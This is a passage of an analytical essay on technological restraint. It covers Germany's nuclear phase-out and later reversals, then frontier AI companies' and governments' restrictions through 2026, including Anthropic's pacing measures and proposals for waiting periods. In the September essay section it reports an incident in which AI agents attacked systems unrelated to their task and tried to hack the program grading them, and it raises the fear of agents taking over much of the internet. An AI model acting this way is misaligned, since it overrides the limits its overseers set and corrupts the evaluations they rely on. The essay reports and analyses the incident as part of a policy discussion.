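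The earlier version valued the 1,100 deaths at $8.7 billion, or about €7 million each. If deaths also made up 70% of the published cost and were valued at the same amount, the range of €3 billion to €8 billion would correspond to about 300 to 800 deaths a year. This estimate is rough because the final paper may have valued each death differently.

Consumers also paid higher electricity prices, which raised profits for most of the companies that generated electricity. Like the rival in the two-firm example at the start, these companies gained from a restriction on someone else.

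### Objections to the estimate

Germany did not burn more fossil fuel after leaving nuclear power, as defenders of the phase-out point out, including in a factsheet on the website of BMK, Austria's climate ministry at the time. This does not refute the economists, who compared actual coal use with what it would have been if the reactors had stayed open. In that case, renewable electricity could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

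The researchers' choice of baseline is more open to dispute. They assumed that the reactors would have kept running after 2011, as the 2010 extension allowed. Under the 2002 law, several of the oldest reactors would have used up their quotas within a few years. Compared with that law, the 2011 decision mainly brought some closures forward, so its cost would be smaller and would shrink over time.

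The expansion of renewable energy is also hard to separate from the phase-out, because both were part of the same political programme. If Germany had kept its reactors, it might have built fewer wind turbines and solar panels, and coal use would have fallen by less than the estimate implies. Deschenes says that the result holds even after accounting for faster investment in renewables, but no model can show what a different parliament would have subsidised.

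The main benefit of closing a reactor is avoiding the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. The world's reactors have had two accidents as serious as Fukushima, counting Fukushima itself, in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have one every 1,000 years. If each accident cost $166 billion, the estimate for Fukushima that Gilbert and colleagues cite, closing the reactors would avoid an average of about $170 million a year in accident costs.

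That is about a twentieth of the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost. An accident in Germany might do more damage than Fukushima, where the wind carried much of the fallout out to sea, but it would have to be about twenty times as expensive as Fukushima to change the conclusion. The calculation leaves out the cost of storing additional waste and the value people place on not living in fear of a disaster. That value could be large, since 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey.

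Synthetic control, the method that Poberejsky and Gex used for Three Mile Island, also suggests that Germany's closures slowed the decline in pollution. In *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, Renuart and Li found that German emissions of nitrogen oxides fell by 7% between 2010 and 2015, while those of the synthetic Germany fell by 14%. In a conference version, *Environmental Impact of 2011 Germany's Nuclear Shutdown* (Li and Renuart, 2023), the gap appeared after 2010, but not when they repeated the analysis as if the closures had happened earlier.

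This supports the direction of the economists' result more than its size. In the conference version, Sweden made up 89% of the synthetic Germany and France the other 11%. Sweden burns hardly any coal for electricity and has a much smaller car industry than Germany, so the two countries' emissions could have diverged for other reasons. The gap also narrowed to about three percentage points by 2019.

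The pro-nuclear environmental group WePlanet estimates in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) that the phase-out had caused 24,000 early deaths and 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide emissions by March 2026. That is about 1,600 deaths a year over the fifteen years since the first closures, well above even the economists' withdrawn figure.

### After the last reactors closed

Germany shut its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, three and a half months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2024) compares the following year with the one before:

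| Terawatt-hours | Year before closure | Year after closure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Just under 30 | 0 |
| Renewable sources | 237 | Nearly 270 |
| Fossil fuels | 210 | About 160 |
| Total demand | 468 | About 460 |
| Net trade | 21 exported | 22 imported |

Germany's coal use fell to its lowest level in more than half a century, so the closures did not cause the return to coal that opponents had predicted. Renewable sources produced enough extra electricity to replace the reactors' output. But the shift from exporting to importing electricity was larger than the lost nuclear output. The previous year had also been unusual, because Germany had brought back coal plants as a precaution and France had needed German electricity. If the reactors had kept running, Germany would probably have burned less coal and gas or imported less electricity.

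The effect on prices seems to have been small. The consultancy Prognos estimated that keeping the three reactors running would have cut the wholesale price of electricity by 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 1% of a household's bill. The German chamber of commerce replied that a weak economy was hiding the real effect. Public opinion had changed by then. In an April 2024 survey, just over 51% of people called the phase-out a mistake and about 28% fully backed it. Conservatives asked for dismantling to stop, but the plants' former operators were sceptical about restarting them.

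### European reversals since 2022

Other European governments began to reverse their restrictions as gas became scarce and expensive. Belgium had passed a law in 2003 to close all its reactors by 2025. In March 2022 it decided to keep two running for another ten years, and in May 2025 its parliament repealed the phase-out and allowed new reactors. The owner, Engie, had been preparing to leave the nuclear business. To persuade it to continue, the state took a half share in the two reactors and accepted responsibility for Engie's nuclear waste in return for €15 billion from the company. Taxpayers will pay the difference if storing the waste costs more than that.

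In January 2024, Sweden removed its limit of ten reactors and the rule that new ones had to be built on existing sites, and in 2025 it approved state aid for building them. In 2023, France repealed its plan to reduce nuclear power to half of its electricity. The Swiss government proposed in 2024 to lift a ban on new reactors that voters had approved in 2017, and the Italian government approved a bill in 2025 to bring nuclear power back.

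Lifting a restriction on nuclear power does not restore the plants and industry lost under it. Belgium could keep reactors that were still running, but Italy would have to build new ones with an industry that last operated a plant in the 1980s. Clean Energy Wire gives a cost estimate of about €50 billion for Hinkley Point, the plant EDF is building in England, so legal permission may not be enough to attract investors.

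### The American order of May 2025

The United States never banned nuclear power, so its reversal has meant changing its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to review all its rules, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. He also ordered it to reconsider both LNT, the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, and ALARA, the rule that owners keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC had rejected petitions to abandon LNT as recently as 2021.

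More than 25 new sets of rules were in preparation by July 2026, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a non-profit that wants more nuclear power. That month the NRC was proposing to drop ALARA, according to the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026). The legal limits on doses would stay the same, and a "graded approach" would require stricter precautions as workers' possible doses came closer to them. The Department of Energy had already stopped using ALARA, and the NRC expected to finish its own rule within months. In late August the NRC was still preparing to make the change, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

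The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change was "just removing the ambiguity". Under ALARA, the requirement to reduce doses as far as is reasonable, owners can always face a demand for more, so a fixed limit makes it clearer when they have done enough. Nieh expected little change at existing large reactors but thought that companies designing small ones could move faster. If he is right about existing plants, ALARA was not costing their owners much.

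The health effects of loosening radiation exposure rules are difficult to predict. Pappas (2026) points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. The annual limit for a member of the public is 100 millirem, about the highest dose that anyone at the edge of the Three Mile Island site could have received from the accident. Pappas adds that cancers caused by radiation are very hard to distinguish from others at doses below a few hundred millirem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, but under the linear no-threshold model, doses below the limits still carry some risk.

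### Data centres and the plants that closed

Much of the new interest in reactors comes from companies that need electricity for AI data centres, which run day and night, as reactors do. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. McDermott reports that Trump wants to quadruple nuclear power production because demand for electricity is surging amid the boom in AI and data centres.

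This demand has revived plants that their owners had closed. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner, Constellation, had shut it in 2019 because it was losing money. Constellation expected to spend $1.6 billion on restarting it. In October 2025 NextEra signed a similar agreement with Google for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which had closed in 2020. The Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, has relied on a federal loan of up to $1.5 billion. In August 2025 the NRC allowed its owner, Holtec, to load fuel again.

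Restarting a reactor is far cheaper than building a new one. Constellation's estimate for restarting its 835-megawatt reactor is about $1,900 per kilowatt, roughly an eighth of the full cost per kilowatt of the new reactors at Vogtle. A buyer's commitment to pay for twenty years also removes much of the price uncertainty that had deterred investors since electricity markets opened to competition.

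The three plants closed because they could not compete with cheaper electricity, so restarting them does not lift a safety restriction. The restarts are evidence that weak demand and low prices had kept some American reactors out of use. But only a few closed plants in the country are in good enough condition to restart, so any large expansion would need new reactors, and the rules matter much more for those.

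### Whether demand from AI is weakening safety rules

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, warned in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that governments were undermining nuclear safety for the sake of AI. It objects to weakening the radiation standards and rushing reviews of unfamiliar designs. It also criticises plans to have AI systems draft the safety documents that regulators rely on, because plausible mistakes could be hard to notice. The institute fears that the NRC will lose its independence under political pressure. In June 2025, a month after his order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner.

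Reformers were complaining about the NRC long before the AI boom. Longstreth and colleagues describe a study that several utilities commissioned in 1994, which found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41% reported retribution from the NRC for refusing such requests. Congress passed laws to modernise the agency in 2019 and 2024. The AI boom has given this existing campaign more urgency and a wealthy group of customers.

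Microsoft's agreement also came eight months before Trump's order, so at least one AI company was willing to pay for nuclear power under the old rules. This weakens the argument that AI companies cannot get nuclear power without looser standards. A faster review could still save the developer of a new reactor a great deal in interest payments.

Even some advocates of reform think the government is moving too fast. Longstreth and colleagues recommend ending mandatory hearings and paying for the NRC's work from general taxation instead of charging applicants. But they want "narrowly targeted adjustments rather than sweeping change", and they propose only assessing ALARA's value. They warn that a complete revision could slow licensing just as applications arrive, because staff and companies need years to learn new procedures. They also fear that reforms could damage public confidence in nuclear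 safety and make investors more cautious.

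## What frontier AI companies and governments have held back, 2019 to 2026

Some of the companies now buying nuclear power for their data centres have restricted their own AI products. Until 2026 most of these restrictions cost them little, because they applied to products that earned almost nothing or to dangers that had not yet arisen.

### Early limits, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English prose, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the nine-month delay cost it almost no revenue. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two graduate students published their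 own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition in June 2020, during protests over police violence. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended sales to the police for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police forces until there was a federal law on facial recognition. The technology was a very small part of each company's business, and specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police.

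In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested about its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security.

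In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause in response. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

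AI companies promised to pause work on their models under certain conditions. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. The policies listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a company would need before going further with a model that had them. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. These promises cost nothing until a model reached a limit, and companies loosened them as their models improved. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

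### Customers that Anthropic refused

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from using its model, Claude. It later said it had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Its sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so even $300 million would have been about 6% of them. Anthropic said the ban was meant to defend America's lead in AI. It also had a commercial reason, because the ban made it harder for Chinese developers to train competing models on Claude's answers.

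Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put much more money at risk. The company did not allow customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it a Friday deadline to let the military use its models as the military saw fit, or risk losing its contract, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic refused. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at about the same time, so the military still had access to AI.

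Anthropic described the likely cost very differently to its customers and to the courts. On 5 March its chief executive assured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). In a court filing days later, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Defence work alone accounted for hundreds of millions of dollars of the revenue at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Both statements could be true, because Rao allowed for customers who read the order more broadly than Amodei thought the law required. But Anthropic also had reason to reassure its customers and to show the court serious harm.

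Any losses were small compared with the company's growth. The Decoder reported in March that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, so these figures do not show that the refusal cost it nothing.

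The case was still in court in late October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

### Mythos and the Glasswing programme

In 2026 Anthropic also kept its Mythos model off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations through its Glasswing programme so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic expected that within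 6 to 12 months many other companies might have comparable models and might release them without similar safeguards.

The restriction therefore gave defenders perhaps a year, and its value depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review of Anthropic's public list by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed, although maintainers may have fixed others without the list showing it.

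### The withdrawals of June 2026

The US government imposed a much more abrupt restriction that summer. A presidential order in June set up a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said this was not a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

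The 19-day withdrawal can have cost Anthropic no more in immediate sales than its total revenue for those days, about $2.4 billion. Mowshowitz gives growth of 45% between the second and third quarters, which puts second-quarter revenue at about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. The two models brought in only part of that revenue, and some customers could switch to older versions of Claude, so the actual loss was probably far smaller.

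There was no obvious lasting damage either. Mowshowitz considers 45% growth in three months disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but he mainly blames strong competition from OpenAI, several unpopular Claude models and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data.

It is harder to tell whether the withdrawal made anyone safer, because without information about the administration's testing framework, outsiders cannot easily judge what had changed by 1 July. The administration was still refusing to release that information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

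### What state laws require

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements:

| Law | In force from | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
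| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. The New York law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes, so these fines are unlikely to deter it. Bad publicity or a lawsuit after an accident would probably be a stronger deterrent.

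These laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and let them decide when a model is too dangerous to release. California can also penalise a company that breaks its own published framework, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. But the company writes the framework and can revise it.

### The September essay

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research. The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

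Amodei gave two reasons for joining them in September. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, which speed up the work further. He wrote that this had drastically accelerated progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

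He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

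Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not require it to slow down or sell less. It has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Their access could make later promises more believable, because they can see whether the company keeps them. The other two steps would impose most of the cost and depend on other companies and governments.

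### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for selling its shares to the public, on 26 October. It warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Nolan counts about 94 pages on risks in a filing of roughly 300.

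Anthropic's legal structure makes costly restraint easier to defend. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board, and the founders' own company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders would find it difficult to overturn a decision to delay a model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's public benefit status.

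Mowshowitz found much less willingness to sacrifice profit in the filing than in Amodei's essays. In his reading, Anthropic played down both the danger and what safety would cost it, and treated pacing beyond the embedded evaluators as something the whole industry would have to do together. He also reports that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, a serious limit on AI that builds AI would threaten the company's main source of future profit.

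Anthropic could afford a short delay. It had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which would be hard to pay for if its growth stopped.

In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Its shares began trading nine days later, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

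### The November measures

Amodei announced several restrictions in his second essay, on 30 November:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Sell its existing models |
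| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | During further testing and work on its monitoring and controls | Use the model in limited ways |
| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | The first 14 days after training | Use older models for the same research |

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, before developers train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Amodei said delaying pretraining would give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, from theft. Anthropic could also do more work on alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and he was prepared to extend it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment and related projects (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic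 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Amodei still rejected a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

To estimate roughly what the pretraining delay might cost, suppose Anthropic's revenue would otherwise keep growing by 45% a quarter, and the delay pushes all that growth back by six weeks. Revenue at any later date would then be about 16% lower than without the delay (1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 0.16). In a quarter that would have brought in $16.8 billion, that is a loss of about $2.6 billion. If the delay sets the company back only two or three days, the loss falls to about 1%, or $170 million. The $2.6 billion figure is probably much too high, because Anthropic can keep improving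 and selling the models it already has.

Investors did not seem to expect a delay to cause a large loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay was published, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the essay contained many other proposals, but the price would more likely have fallen if investors had thought a delay would be very expensive.

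### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. If Anthropic's researchers find better training methods in December, the model they start training in January can be better than the one they would have started in November.

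The 14-day wait should have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to every new frontier model. Amodei proposed that the law should require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and compared the idea to a control rod in a reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated the effect of both waiting periods, using the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress:

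| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because researchers get each generation of models later and so start using it to develop the next one later. But the delay remains modest because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same forecasting model. Lifland also warns that his figures are medians from very wide ranges.

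In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would add about a tenth of a year, and the 60-day version about a third of a year. Both estimates depend on the wait continuing throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has described its version as an experiment. If OpenAI or a Chinese company did not wait, it could develop models with dangerous capabilities just as soon.

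Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days grossly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In those terms, he thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85, when the only safe course is to stop. Lifland sees some value in practising the technique. But he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

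Forecasts of this kind leave out one of the delay's main purposes. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it could stop a hostile government or criminal group from immediately acquiring a powerful model. That benefit does not depend on how much later the model arrives.

Some people also wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The embedded evaluators should be able to check Anthropic's training plans, if their access is as wide as the company says.

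### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal does not yet oblige OpenAI to hold anything back, so it has cost the company nothing.

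A limit of this kind needs a measure of ability that every company will accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next in a passage of *n* words, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 1 in 8, its perplexity falls to 8. A limit would require a company to demonstrate new safeguards before its models went below a set perplexity.

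Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected companies under such a limit to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

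### Whether Anthropic has "given up revenue"

Amodei's claim is about both revenue and Anthropic's lead over its rivals. The best evidence about revenue is the ban on Chinese-controlled firms. The lost revenue was large enough to matter at the time, but the figure comes from Anthropic, and the ban also protected the company from competitors.

The refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude is better evidence of willingness to pay, because Anthropic kept to its terms after the government threatened it. The company did not know then how much it would lose, and Rao's estimate suggests the loss could have been billions of dollars. The refusal is weaker evidence about slowing AI down, because the dispute was over what customers could do with Claude rather than how capable Claude should become.

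Anthropic can cite its decision not to release Claude in 2022 as evidence for the claim about its lead. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first version that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly gained an enormous audience. Anthropic might have had that audience first, although no one can know whether an earlier Claude would have been as popular.

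The claim is therefore true in at least one case and plausible in others. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says it does not always do so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects more strongly to the strategy behind these sacrifices. Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front so that its example will push rivals to become safer. Mowshowitz answers that this also pushes them to build superintelligence faster, and he thinks even Anthropic's own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". On that view, the revenue Anthropic loses to delays does not make up for the danger it adds by competing.

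In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Semafor's technology editor doubts that pacing is much of a sacrifice and suggests that a race costing billions of dollars may not be the best way to sell AI (Albergotti, 2026). A company that slowed down together with its rivals could spend less on training and earn more from the models it already has. The rise in Anthropic's share price after the November essay and the timing of the September essay, two months before the share offering, both fit this view.

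The argument is stronger for a slowdown that binds everyone than for a delay by Anthropic alone, which gives its rivals a chance to catch up. It is also hard to reconcile with a business plan that depends on recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic is sincere about that plan, the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants to make law would cost the company far more than anything it has done voluntarily.

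## Whether the precedents transfer to frontier AI

People who take encouragement from the older cases are relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with three premises:

1. Societies have held back technologies that were worth a great deal.
2. They did so because they feared harm.
3. The conditions that allowed them to do it also hold for frontier AI.

If all three premises are true, governments and companies could restrain frontier AI. They might still be wrong to do so, and Maas, whose 2022 essay surveys dozens of historical cases, says that history does not settle whether they should. Restraint might also be possible even if a premise is false, since people might hold AI back in a way no one has tried before.

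### Whether anyone gave up something valuable

Maas's examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered. They also include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. These cases show that restraint is possible, but not that it is common. Fifty abandoned technologies would be half of the total if 100 dangerous technologies had tempted people, but only 1% if 5,000 had. Maas may be right that people have forgotten many cases of restraint, but nobody has counted the technologies that went ahead.

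Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in a 2023 book that technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, spread by default. Even if he is right, the spread of a technology can take a long time, as it did in Japan, where rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk from AI, so a delay could be worthwhile even if AI eventually spreads.

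Besides nuclear power, AI Impacts studied deliberate-infection vaccine trials and a form of geoengineering that sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This geoengineering could bring benefits of up to $10 trillion a year. AI Impacts is not surprised that no one has done it yet, because the particles would work within months or years and global warming is not yet very expensive. The lack of research is harder to explain. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test their equipment, without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, objected, and the flight never took place. Opponents argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but researchers cannot show this without experiments.

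An ordinary vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants catch the disease by chance. If 1 in 100 unvaccinated people catches it within three months, researchers need 15,000 of them to observe 150 cases in that time. A challenge trial, which infects volunteers deliberately, can use far fewer people and finish sooner. AI Impacts counts at least 60 such trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018. No one tested a Covid vaccine this way until regulators had approved several.

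In both cases society probably gave up something valuable, but it is doubtful that any company gave up much profit. The two cases are therefore better evidence of what public institutions will give up than of what a profitable industry will.

### Whether fear of harm was the reason

Many of the technologies on these lists failed for other reasons. According to Maas, officials' conflicts of interest ended the French hovertrain, and infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme. He finds treaties, public pressure or genuine concern about risks in only a few cases. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 1968 after public protests, but the government also thought the weapons were too expensive and of little use as a deterrent.

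Jeffrey Heninger's longer list in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* has the same problem. It includes the Chinese treasure fleets, which the Ming dynasty stopped in the early 1400s, and the inventions that Bell Labs might have made if an antitrust case had not broken up its parent company. Neither was an attempt to avoid a hazard. The list also includes biological weapons, which the Soviet Union promised by treaty not to develop but kept developing.

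Heninger's main claim is that one industry can stall while the rest of society carries on. In 1973 the AEC expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of US electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about 20%. The economy still kept growing, and other industries kept innovating. Heninger asks what someone in 1978 would have predicted on hearing that the United States would complete no newly started reactor until 2023. That person might have guessed that a war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship lay ahead.

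He was answering people who thought that a long halt to AI would be disastrous or would require a tyranny. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2023 that he expected the future to be "short and grim" if AI never arrived. Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. The nuclear case is a fair reply to the claim about tyranny, because ordinary regulators and cautious investors were enough to stop new reactor orders.

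Nuclear power is weaker evidence that regulators can stall an industry by themselves. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly and money was short. The country also had other ways of making electricity. If AI speeds up research in medicine, energy and every other field, as its developers expect, stalling it would hold back those fields too. Heninger answers that policymakers cannot tell such promises from the hype that surrounds every new technology. He puts the longest well-supported pauses at about 50 years.

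### Norms, profits and substitutes

Maas names three features that have helped people to give up a technology voluntarily: long and uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell before it is finished, control by a single institution, and public dislike. In 2022 he thought that AI had these features weakly or not at all. Since then, AI companies have found a great deal to sell while they continue developing the technology.

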